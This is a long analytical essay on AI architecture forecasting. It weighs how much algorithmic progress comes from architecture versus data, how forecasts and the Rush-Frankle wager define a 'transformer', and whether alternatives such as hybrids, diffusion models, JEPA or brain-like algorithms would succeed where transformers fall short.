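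Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models using different combinations of published model recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. At $10^{19}$ operations, the newer recipes reduced the computation needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 3.7, while the newer data reduced it by a factor of 12.0. The recipes included optimisers and training settings as well as architectures, so architectures alone probably contributed less than a factor of 3.7.

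These models were small, and Patel and Han expect careful data selection to matter less for large ones, which have room to learn from more varied text. They also argue that the main value of many model improvements is to make large training runs possible, which efficiency does not measure. A normalisation method that stops a run from failing on thousands of processors may barely improve efficiency in a small test.

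Long contexts are another benefit that these measurements largely miss. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, treats methods of shrinking the KV cache separately because their value is hard to express as a saving in training computation. Excluding those methods and the Chinchilla correction, he guesses that improvements to the learning algorithm since the transformer have gained less than a factor of 10. Byrnes stresses that he is not an expert on training language models, and his figure relies partly on Gundlach and colleagues.

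Byrnes also checked his account against nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2's benchmark performance for $73. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, roughly 600 times as much. He suggests that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better data for 8, the learning algorithm for 5 and more efficient software for 2.5. These are guesses chosen to fit the known total, so they show that his account is possible but don't confirm it.

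The newest architectures offer gains of a similar size. Olmo Hybrid needs 35 to 49% fewer training tokens, a 1.5- to 2-fold gain in token efficiency. Kimi K3 is 2.5 times as efficient as K2, but that gain also includes better data and training recipes, and Moonshot AI does not break it down. A single figure cannot show whether the advantage grows with scale.

### Estimates of total progress

Estimates for the whole field are much higher, because they include more than architecture. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places models evaluated on different benchmarks on a single capability scale. It estimates that the training computation needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year. This method cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of data. Benchmark scores also depend on post-training and on how long a model reasons before answering,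 so improvements in those areas count as algorithmic progress.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a figure ten times higher. For each level of capability, the post looks at the model that reached it with the least computation so far. This measures how quickly others can catch up with an existing level, which may be easier than advancing the frontier because they can train on the outputs of stronger models. The headline figure also depends on weights that the post's author assigned to the levels by judgement.

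| Estimate | Gain per year | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.1 times | Architecture, optimisers and the balance of model size and data |
| Patel and Han, model recipes, 2019–2025 | 1.2 times | Architecture, optimisers and training settings |
| Patel and Han, data, 2019–2025 | 1.5 times | Collecting and filtering text |
| Byrnes, since 2018 | Up to 1.3 times | Architecture and optimisers, without long-context methods |
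| Ho and colleagues | About 6 times | Everything except the amount of training computation |
| MIRI | About 60 times | The same, for catching up with earlier models |

If model improvements contribute a factor of 1.2 to 1.3 a year and total progress is sixfold a year, they account for 10 to 15% of progress on a logarithmic scale. This comparison is rough because the studies cover different periods and the lower figures come mostly from small models.

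Anthropic's recent data also suggest large gains outside architecture. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. Anthropic has clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), although a reply notes that the largest models may be exceptions.

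Kaplan's essay separates pretraining from reinforcement learning because pretraining loss does not depend on later training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than its reasoning model o3, but GPT-4.5 scored 137 and o3 scored 149. A more efficient architecture would normally lower the pretraining loss, so most of these differences probably come from later training and longer reasoning. The published figures do not separate the effects of architecture and data within pretraining.

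OpenAI's progress in pretraining has recently sped up as well. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A new architecture could be one reason, but so could larger training runs or data with more code. Radar Digital reports that measures of capability have not accelerated as much.

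### Small steps, or another change like the transformer?

One reading of this history is that the transformer was a one-off, and that architectural work now produces modest gains that stay about the same at every scale. The results since 2017 mostly fit this reading. Even if all of K3's 2.5-fold gain came from its architecture, it would be far smaller than the estimated 352-fold gain from the transformer.

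Gundlach and colleagues suggest that if most of the gain came from one architectural change, progress may consist of long periods of small improvements with an occasional large jump, and the next jump might also require a new architecture. They warn that such an architecture could look unremarkable, or even worse than existing ones, in the small experiments researchers use to decide what to scale up.

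The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was easy to detect, since in these experiments it was already 14 times as efficient at $10^{16}$ operations. No current alternative has shown a lead close to that over transformers, but a smaller advantage that grows with scale would be hard to detect. The transformer's exponent was about a third larger than the LSTM's. Merrill and colleagues found almost identical data exponents for transformers and hybrids, but the intervals are wide enough to allow a difference of that size.

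Judging by this record, the next new architecture will probably bring modest gains, with some chance of a much larger one. That chance is hard to estimate from the record because the transformer is the only architectural change of its size since 2012.

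## What counts as a transformer when a forecast is settled?

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model of early December 2026, uses softmax attention in only 24 of its 93 layers. Whether it counts as a transformer depends mostly on how the word is defined, and the definition could affect who wins a well-known bet and how several forecasting questions resolve.

### The wager between Sasha Rush and Jonathan Frankle

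By October 2022, Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech and Jonathan Frankle, then at Harvard and now at Databricks, had bet on whether a "Transformer-like model" would still be the best performer in "most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing" on January 1, 2027. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* reproduces the proposition. Frankle bet that it would hold, and Rush bet that it would not.

Rush explained his reasons in *Podcast episode* (Potts, 2022). While preparing a talk on how transformers had changed in five years, he concluded that the core design had not changed in any important way. He was also interested in S4, an early state space model, and wanted to see whether something that different could replace the transformer. But he already expected to lose, because teams that train very large models have to plan years ahead and tend to avoid risky changes.

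Frankle said in a late-2024 podcast that he still felt "very good" about the bet, according to a summary by TubeGraph. He argued that good architectures are very hard to find, and that it took about a generation to get from the LSTM to the transformer. In his view, science moves in big leaps followed by periods of consolidation, so it would be ahistorical to expect something to replace the transformer.

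Neither Rush nor Frankle seems to have ruled publicly on hybrids. A trader on Manifold, a forecasting site that uses play money, reported asking Rush about mixture-of-experts models and being told that such a model is a transformer as long as its experts are. Another trader asked about Jamba, an early hybrid of attention and Mamba layers, and got no clear answer. Rush told Potts that he wasn't sure whether a model built mostly from self-attention blocks but trained with a diffusion loss would count, and that he would have to ask Frankle. They don't appear to have a more formal procedure, and one trader complained that the wager's website gives no details.

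Tri Dao, who helped develop Mamba, anticipated the difficulty in *Interviewing Tri Dao and Michael Poli of Together AI* (Lambert, 2023). When asked whether Rush might win, he said he expected developers to add ideas from state space models and linear attention to the transformer, and that "maybe we'll still call them Transformer."

Developers have since taken more risks than Rush expected. Mamba-2 layers, which descend from S4, make up 48 of the 60 sequence-mixing layers in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. This may not help Rush win, though. He would need evidence that the highest-scoring models are not "Transformer-like", but those models are closed and their developers have not published the designs. Even if they turned out to be hybrids similar to Kimi K3, Frankle could point out that they keep the feed-forward parts, the residual stream and some of the attention of the 2017 design. Frankle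 will very likely win unless the two agree that hybrids don't count as "Transformer-like" and the leading laboratories reveal that they use them.

### The odds on Metaculus and Manifold

On the forecasting site Metaculus, will_aldred and elifland wrote a matching question (2024) on whether transformers will still lead on most language benchmarks on the same date. The community put the probability at 72% in October 2024. Metaculus showed 90% in February 2025 and 98%, from 19 forecasters, in November 2025. The question closes on December 31, 2026, and should resolve two days later. Its title refers to "transformer models" rather than "Transformer-like" ones, so a hybrid could in principle cause the question and the wager to resolve differently.

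Traders on Manifold have been much less confident about the wager. Their market was at 56% in August 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Some of the difference from Metaculus could reflect doubts about how hybrids will count, but traders also have less reason to correct a wrong price when they are using play money.

Kimi K3.1 Pro matters more directly for Manifold's *When will a non-Transformer model become the top open source LLM?*, because on a ranking that K3.1 Pro leads, the answer depends on whether the model is a transformer. In November 2025, traders gave a 60% chance that a non-transformer would take the top spot by the end of 2026. Traders gave only a 15% chance of a yes in Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* Both forecasts could be reasonable, because the second question also covers computer vision, time series and how widely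 companies use each design.

Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* defines a transformer in much more detail. Attention, including linear attention, must do more than half of the mixing of information between tokens. Recurrence, convolution and state space operations, such as those in Mamba, RWKV and S4, do not count as attention. Hybrids are judged by the number of parameters in the relevant layers. If the design is unclear or secret, the developer's description decides. The probability fell from 51% in an earlier version of the page to 44% in late February 2026.

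The rule for secret designs makes a yes more likely. The T in OpenAI's "GPT" stands for "transformer", and a company could keep the name after replacing most of the attention layers. If a closed laboratory built the first AGI, the market might therefore resolve based on a name chosen years earlier.

### Three definitions and five systems

A narrow definition would require softmax attention, the ordinary kind, in most of the layers that mix information between tokens. A broader definition, used in the Manifold question, also accepts linear attention in those layers. The loosest common definition requires only that some layers use softmax attention. The table applies all three definitions, counting layers for simplicity.

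| System | Mostly softmax attention | Mostly attention, including linear | Some softmax attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style transformer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | No (24 of 93 layers) | Yes, if Kimi Delta Attention counts | Yes |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | No (12 of 60 layers) | Yes by its mathematics, no by its name | Yes |
| Pure Mamba-2 model | No | Yes by its mathematics, no by its name | No |
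| DiffusionGemma | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the GPT-style transformer and DiffusionGemma pass every test. If we go by the mathematics, all five systems pass the middle test, including one with no softmax attention. A forecast that the first AGI will be a transformer would then be fairly safe, but we would learn very little from it about the design.

Requiring full attention would make the first definition even stricter. Meta's Muse Wonder would fail because most of its layers use a sliding window. K3.1 Pro would fail even the last test because its 24 attention layers are sparse. GLM-5.2 would also fail that test because it has sparse attention in every layer, though hardly anyone would call it an alternative to the transformer.

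### Where the definitions break

The middle definition can classify identical models differently, because Mamba-2 computes a form of linear attention, as Dao and Gu proved. Two companies could release models with the same weights and code, one describing its layers as linear attention with a decay and the other describing them as state space layers. Under the wording of the Manifold question, only the first would count as a transformer. The proof does not fully cover the original Mamba.

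RWKV has the same problem. The Manifold question lists it as a non-transformer, but its developers wrote in the abstract of their first paper (reproduced in Latent Space, 2024) that it uses linear attention and can be formulated "as either a Transformer or an RNN". *Transformers are RNNs* is also the title of the 2020 paper that introduced linear attention. Michael Poli, who worked on the hybrid StripedHyena, told Lambert that linear attention, linear RNNs and state space models share a basic formulation.

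Kimi Delta Attention is also ambiguous, because it has "attention" in its name but uses the delta rule and is a close relative of Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in Qwen3.5. Someone judging by names could call Kimi K3 a transformer and Qwen3.5 a mostly recurrent model, although both have about three recurrent layers for every attention layer.

Even when people agree on which layers are attention, they can disagree about what makes up "most" of the mixing. K3's share of attention, counting only softmax attention, varies enormously with the measure:

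| Measure | Share due to attention in Kimi K3 |
|---|---|
| Number of layers | 26% |
| Memory used for earlier text, after 1,000 tokens | 11% |
| Memory used for earlier text, after about a million tokens | 99% |

The last two figures differ because only the attention layers' memory grows with the text. After about 7,900 tokens, it exceeds the recurrent layers' fixed 207 MiB. The Manifold question's measure is parameters. For the attention layers to reach half of the total by that measure, each would need almost three times as many mixing parameters as each recurrent layer. But the number of parameters is a poor guide to how much information a layer moves, because it stays the same however long the text is.

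Counting layers also fails if a single layer contains both kinds of mixer. If every layer is half attention and half Mamba, they all count as both attention layers and recurrent layers. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (Bae, Acun and colleagues, 2025) studies this type of hybrid as well as the type that alternates layers.

DiffusionGemma passes all three tests because they concern the mixer and ignore the generation procedure. Manifold's *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?*, however, counts diffusion language models, but not mixture-of-experts models, as meaningfully different from transformers. In the comments on Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, someone asked whether an autoregressive diffusion model was a transformer and was told that it probably was not. Under a test based on the generation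 procedure, DiffusionGemma would count as a transformer when it writes one token at a time but not when it denoises, even though it uses the same weights for both.

### What people mean by "LLM"

"Large language model" is at least as ambiguous. Some people use it for an architecture, roughly a large transformer trained on text. Others use it for any network trained on a particular objective, usually next-token prediction, regardless of architecture. In everyday use it often means a product such as ChatGPT or Claude, including its tools, memory and any other programs it relies on.

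Suppose someone predicts that LLMs will not reach AGI. The table shows whether the prediction would be true or false if the first AGI were one of three imagined systems.

| The first AGI | LLM as architecture (mostly softmax attention) | LLM as objective (next-token prediction) | LLM as product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hybrid like Kimi K3 | True | False | False |
| A text diffusion model like iLLaDA | False | True | False |
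| A GPT-style transformer that needs a separate planning program | True | True | False |

In the first case, the forecaster could claim to have been right about LLMs even though the AGI had learned from text in the usual way and seemed like any other chatbot to its users. In the third, the product succeeds even though the network inside it falls short by itself. DiffusionGemma would be hard to place in the middle column, because most of its knowledge comes from its earlier training as Gemma 4, through next-token prediction.

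The training objective can also make a forecast ambiguous. Developers train leading models with reinforcement learning as well as next-token prediction. If "LLM" means a model trained only to predict text, then most current assistants are not LLMs, and their success could not prove the forecast wrong. A forecaster who uses this definition should say so, since most readers will assume the forecast is about those assistants.

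Differences in wording can make it hard to tell whether experts disagree. Manifold's *Are Transformers “the last technology to do all of ML” (before AGI)?* collects several expert views. Jerry Tworek, who led work on reasoning models at OpenAI, thinks transformers are "pretty clearly not" the last technology. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects AGI to need one or two more breakthroughs but to have "large foundation models" as a key component. Yann LeCun argues that LLMs will never reach humanlike intelligence. Tworek and Hassabis could both be right if the missing breakthrough is a new kind of foundation model. LeCun's claim is harder to reconcile with Hassabis's, but whether they conflict also depends on how much someone can add to an LLM before it stops being an LLM.

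The question has four possible answers, and they overlap. An AGI built like DiffusionGemma would fit the answer that transformers are still key, which had a 50% probability. It would also fit the answer about foundation models that are not transformers, which had a 5% probability and gives diffusion as an example.

### What a well-written question should specify

Most of these problems go away if the question defines layers by what they do. For example, a layer could count as attention if it draws on separate entries for individual tokens, and as recurrent if it blends earlier tokens into a fixed-size state. Softmax attention would then count as attention, whether full, sparse or limited to a window. Linear attention, Mamba-2 and Kimi Delta Attention would all count as recurrent, whatever their developers called them.

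The author of a question also has to decide:

- what share of attention is enough, and whether to count layers, parameters or something else
- whether a transformer or LLM has to generate one token at a time
- whether the network must succeed alone or can use tools and other programs, and which part to judge if a system contains several models
- which ranking or test identifies the winner, on what date, and who decides if the results conflict
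- what happens if the developer keeps the design secret

The default for unclear cases can matter as much as the definition of a transformer. The Manifold question about 2026 resolves yes if the result is too close to call, because nothing would then have clearly surpassed transformers. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* lists the components a transformer-like architecture must have, but its author alone decides which model is the most capable.

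A successor to the Rush and Frankle wager could be a bet on whether the top model on a named index on January 1, 2028 will use attention, as defined above, in at least half of its sequence-mixing layers. The bet would be void if the developer had not published the layer design within six months. Under that rule, a bet on the leading models of December 2026 would probably be void.

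## If transformers fall short of AGI, would another architecture be likely to succeed?

It depends on why transformers fall short. If attention is to blame, a recurrent model might do better. But most of the limits critics point to come from how developers train language models, and a Mamba model or a text diffusion model trained the same way would share them. The best-known critics also want something other than a replacement for attention. Yann LeCun wants models that learn to predict the physical world, and Steven Byrnes expects AGI to need a learning algorithm closer to the brain's.

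### Forecasts that name no architecture

Forecasters can avoid arguments over what counts as a transformer by defining AGI by what it can do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. A transformer, a hybrid or an architecture not yet invented could qualify.

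The institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance and, if it does happen, a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of about 20%, 40% and 60% for those years, though these are rough because they combine medians from separate answers. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

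The survey ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, so it predates most of the models discussed above. Progress was already faster than the panel expected. The median expert predicted that by the end of the year, the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos reached 3.1 hours on May 8, while the survey was still open.

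Other forecasters extrapolate from computation. The AI Futures Model, whose latest results appear in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), originally predicted when AI would become so useful for coding that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it. The model used the length of tasks that AI can complete to estimate how much effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) this would require. A new architecture would affect such a forecast only if it changed the trend being extrapolated.

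The blogger Scott Alexander defends this approach in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), even for people who think that language models will never become AGI. He starts with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb on which something that has lasted t years will probably last about t more. In its usual mathematical form, the chance that it ends within the next s years is

$$P=\frac{s}{t+s}$$

Alexander uses the transformer's age, nine years, to estimate a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, which by the same method gives a 25% chance of an advance as important as deep learning within about five years. He also expects a new method to be used soon after it is invented, because the large data centres it would need already exist.

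The same formula gives a 25% chance that the next transformer-sized advance takes more than 27 years, so it supports long timelines almost as well as short ones. It also uses only one fact, the age of the current method. Alexander's second argument, which doesn't depend on the formula, is that companies have little reason to adopt new paradigms while scaling still works. If scaling stopped working, he thinks they would try existing proposals and pick up where language models left off. That is plausible for a new sequence mixer, which can reuse the same text and most of the same software. A system that learns by acting in the world might need new data and new tests, and could start well behind them.

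### LeCun's case for world models

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award and left Meta to co-found AMI Labs, doesn't believe language models are on the path to human-level intelligence. On October 12, 2026, he said in Seoul that the next breakthrough would come from systems that can understand and predict the physical world, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). As evidence, he said that a teenager can learn to drive in a few hours of practice, while no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. He accepts that language models do well at coding and maths, where the sequences are more predictable.

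LeCun gave a fuller argument to Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*. Gamble's firm is an investor in AMI Labs, so this is a sympathetic account. LeCun argues first that text contains too little information. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and each eye has about a million nerve fibres carrying roughly one byte per second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million fibres × 1 byte per second ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

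A large language model is pretrained on about this much data, which LeCun says would take a person 400,000 years to read.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because successive images on the retina are nearly identical, so most of those bytes add little information. People who are blind from birth develop full human intelligence without visual input. Developers also already train transformers on video.

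LeCun's second argument is that an intelligent system must predict the consequences of its actions before it acts. His attempts to train systems to do this from video failed for about ten years because he was trying to predict every pixel. If someone lets go of an upright pen, we know it will fall but not in which direction. A network that has to predict the pixels will produce a blur. A video diffusion model avoids the blur, but it still has to generate details that don't matter for planning.

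His alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), makes its predictions about an abstract summary. An encoder E turns each observation x into a vector, and a predictor P estimates the next vector from the current one and the action a. In simplified form, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert P(E(x_t),a_t)-E(x_{t+1})\rVert^2$$

The encoder can leave out the direction in which the pen fell and keep the fact that it fell. Training needs an extra constraint, because an encoder that produced the same vector for every input would have a loss of zero but be useless.

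To plan, the system tries out actions in the predictor. Suppose a robot must push a cup 10 centimetres, and the predictor estimates that three possible pushes would move it 7, 11 and 16 centimetres. The robot chooses the second push, observes the result and plans again. LeCun regards this kind of search as the basis of reasoning, and he describes a language model's written reasoning as a very inefficient way to approximate it.

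JEPA differs from a language model in its objective and data, but it can use the same sequence mixer. Meta's first JEPA models for images and video used transformers. If a larger one became AGI, LeCun would have been right about language models, but a forecast that AGI would be a transformer could also be correct.

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, also put most of the blame on training. They object that engineers collect the data, choose the losses and run each phase in a fixed order, and that the finished model then learns essentially nothing. They propose a system with three parts. System A learns by observing, System B learns by acting and receiving rewards, and System M decides when to use each and what data to learn from. They list GPT as an example of System A, so on this view next-token prediction is useful but provides only one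 kind of learning. Their proposal is a roadmap, and they acknowledge that nobody has an effective way to build such a system at scale.

It is also unclear whether a world model would lead to general intelligence. 蒋 (2026) reports in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects that the term has come to stand for everything current AI lacks. In her view, researchers don't know what such a model should represent or whether representing physical reality would produce intelligence that generalises. She agrees with LeCun that language models are often poor at spatial problems. In a 2024 study, a language model trained on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxis gave sensible routes but did badly when it had to make detours, which suggests that it had not learned a reliable map. However, that model had learned only from directions, so the result is weak evidence about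 models that also train on maps, images and much else.

LeCun's broader claim that language models can't predict the consequences of their actions is too strong. A coding agent that completes a long project has to anticipate what its changes will do and then check by running the program. LeCun could reply that coding is one of his exceptions, but models like Kimi K3 can also operate a computer fairly well, and the exceptions cover more economically valuable work every year. His case is stronger for robots. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports that, at a conference in July, he called language models "completely useless, essentially" for signals such as video and industrial sensor data.

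### Byrnes's case for a brain-like algorithm

Byrnes, a physicist by training and a research fellow at Astera, wants a more radical change. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that language models will never be able to found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help, even with better post-training and tools. People can do this, so some algorithm must be able to. Byrnes thinks it is mostly a general learning algorithm in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and that it must be fairly simple because its design fits in the human genome.

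If he is right, trends in language models are a poor guide to when AGI will arrive. He guesses that a brain-like system could train on a single gaming graphics card. He expects that once such systems did anything impressive, superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years of further research. He puts AGI 5 to 25 years away, but with little confidence.

The brain shows that another algorithm exists, but not that researchers will find it soon or that language models cannot reach the same abilities in a different way. Byrnes does not argue in that essay that language models cannot do this, but he gives a reason to think so in the discussion of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (March 2026). He imagines training a language model on text with all linear algebra removed, then giving it several textbooks on the subject. He predicts that it could not build on the ideas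 in them, however long it reasoned.

His argument depends on the fact that, within one pass, information in a transformer moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Understanding eigenvectors requires first understanding matrices and matrix multiplication, and each concept may take several layers. The model can write down a conclusion, but on the next pass it has to process that note and the textbooks from the bottom layer up, with the same weights as before. A student avoids this problem because learning changes her brain, so after a few weeks she understands a sentence about matrices at once.

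A commenter replied that the model could write explanations suited to its own early layers. The KV cache would store the resulting representations, and the model could use them when processing later tokens, much as it uses knowledge in its weights. Reinforcement learning could reward explanations that worked. The commenter thinks current models are bad at this but that more scaling could plausibly fix it. The commenter also thinks automating AI research may not require learning a whole new field in this way.

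Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes described it. He also cited mathematicians who thought language models had not come up with useful new concepts. AI systems have since proved major results such as VP ≠ VNP, which makes it less likely that their reasoning is severely limited, but a proof can settle an old question without introducing new concepts.

Another commenter suggested changing the architecture so that the first layer reads what the last layer computed for the previous token. Complex ideas could then pass straight back to the start of the network without first becoming words. Mamba and Kimi K3 lack this form of recurrence, because each layer's state receives only what the layers below have computed. The change would prevent training from running in parallel across tokens, as in a classical RNN.

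### Will ordinary improvements be enough?

Many people at the leading companies expect the current approach to keep working. Dubach notes in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in March 2026 that he didn't see a wall. On this view, problems like learning after deployment need engineering more than a new theory. *When Memories Get Good* suggests training models to write notes that help them in later tasks, with a penalty for length so that the notes fit in the context window. Its author had not tested the idea. A method that Sakana AI published in February 2026 trains a second network to turn a document directly into a small change to a language model's weights. Byrnes doesn't consider this real continual learning, but it shows that a transformer's weights can change after training.

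Two of the transformer's inventors, Łukasz Kaiser and Llion Jones, took part in a debate in May 2026 on whether something should replace it. Their other public statements suggest they may agree in part. Kaiser, formerly of OpenAI, says OpenAI's coding agent has made his research ten times as productive, according to Unsupervised Learning's *AI Research Legend's Honest Assessment of Where We Are*. But he is unsure whether transformers can generalise the way people do. Jones thinks the field has settled in a "local minimum", a design that is better than its close neighbours but not the best available. *The Post-Transformer Era* quotes him as regretting that current models work so well, because this makes their problems easy to ignore.

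Someone can expect a better architecture without thinking AGI needs one. Dubach also quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman, who bets that researchers will find a design that improves on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs. Such a design could make AGI much cheaper or bring it about sooner, even if transformers would eventually have led to it.

### Which part of the model causes each limit?

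Critics often argue against transformers by listing their weaknesses. The table separates these weaknesses by cause and shows whether the architectures in this comparison would remove them. In the table, "diffusion" means a diffusion model that still uses attention.

| Alleged limit | Main cause | Would an RNN or SSM remove it? | Would diffusion remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of long texts | Mixer | Yes, but with worse exact recall | No |
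| State tracking | Mixer and fixed depth | Yes, if the state update is suitable | Partly, by adding passes |
| No learning after deployment | Training | No | No |
| Need for huge amounts of data | Objective, data and training | No, though hybrids need somewhat less | Partly, if computation is plentiful |
| Weak planning | Objective and training | No | Perhaps, for some tasks |
| Poor grounding in the physical world | Data and objective | No | Only if it trains on video or actions |

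The first two rows give the best case for a new mixer, but even there the gain involves a trade-off. Dubach cites a proof by Josh Alman and Hantao Yu that, under an unproven assumption from complexity theory, some tasks are beyond every mixer whose computation grows more slowly than the square of the text's length. Transformers can also get around the limits in those two rows with sparse attention and written reasoning. These workarounds use extra computation or memory, but a forecaster would need a reason to think that this alone could prevent AGI.

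Whether a model learns after deployment depends mainly on training, because developers choose to freeze the weights. An article on the news site Transformer, *Teaching AI to learn*, compares a chatbot's memory to the notes that a man with amnesia leaves for himself, because the system can look them up but its weights stay the same. The article also explains that developers are cautious because, if every conversation changed the model, even well-meaning users would probably make it forget much of its original training. An RNN whose weights were updated this way would have the same problem.

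Layers with the delta rule keep learning as they process text, but this learning changes only their state. The states in Kimi K3 hold about 109 million numbers, or one for every 26,000 of its 2.8 trillion parameters. These states can keep track of a conversation, but they have little room for the skills that a person builds up over years in a job.

The need for data also has little to do with the mixer. If pretraining text would take 400,000 years to read, someone who read for 20 years would get through a 20,000th of it. Even Olmo Hybrid's largest saving, about half, would leave a model needing about 10,000 times as much text as that person read. Diffusion models can learn more from repeated text, but they need much more computation to do so. LeCun and Byrnes both expect a larger gain from a different way of learning.

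Planning is harder to attribute to one component. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token, not for reaching a goal. Reinforcement learning instead rewards the result of a long series of steps, and it works with any of these architectures. Diffusion lets a model revise the start of a plan after working out the end, though DiffusionGemma can do so only within a block. ViDecide's gains on puzzles came from changes to training and generation, and it still uses attention.

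Grounding depends mostly on a model's training data. A diffusion transformer trained on video can learn from footage of falling objects, while one trained on text has only written descriptions of them. Adding recurrent layers to a text model would still leave it with only text to learn from. However, recurrent layers could reduce the compute needed to process long videos, so a better architecture might help with grounding indirectly.

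### What shared limits do to the odds

We can use invented numbers to see why the causes matter. Suppose transformers have a 50% chance of being enough for AGI by some date. If they are not, the total depends on how likely an alternative is to succeed where they failed. If its limits are independent of theirs, we might put that at 40%:

50% + 50% × 40% = 70%

If it shares most of their limits, we might put it at 10%:

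50% + 50% × 10% = 55%

The 10% could come from estimating why transformers fell short. Suppose there is a 15% chance that the mixer was the obstacle, and that a new mixer would then succeed half the time. In the other 85% of cases, the obstacle was the data or the training, and a new mixer would succeed only 3% of the time. The total is 7.5% + 2.6%, or about 10%.

An alternative can share the transformer's limits without being a worse design. In the table below, its overall chance of being enough for AGI is 40% whether the limits are shared or independent. If they are independent, the chance stays at 40% whether or not transformers are enough. If they are shared, it is 70% when transformers are enough and 10% when they are not.

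| Which would be enough for AGI? | Independent limits | Shared limits |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 20% | 35% |
| Only transformers | 30% | 15% |
| Only the alternative | 20% | 5% |
| Neither | 30% | 45% |
| **At least one** | **70%** | **55%** |

Because of this overlap, if transformers turn out to be enough, a recurrent model or hybrid that learned from the same data would probably be enough too, and companies could switch to whichever was cheapest. But the overlap also raises the chance that neither works from 30% to 45%, because the same missing element can stop both.

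Whether the limits are independent or shared matters most to someone who is convinced that transformers will fail. If the limits are independent, that conviction lowers the chance of AGI by the chosen date from 70% to 40%. If they are shared, it lowers the chance from 55% to 10%. A sceptic who blames frozen weights or a lack of physical experience should be almost as sceptical of Mamba and text diffusion models, which have the same limitations.

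JEPA and a brain-like algorithm are more likely to have limits independent of the transformer's, because they change how the system learns. But 40% may be too high for them if the date is close. Nobody has discovered Byrnes's algorithm yet, and no JEPA system has come near current language models at coding, maths or office work. Both could also have limits that nobody has had the chance to find.
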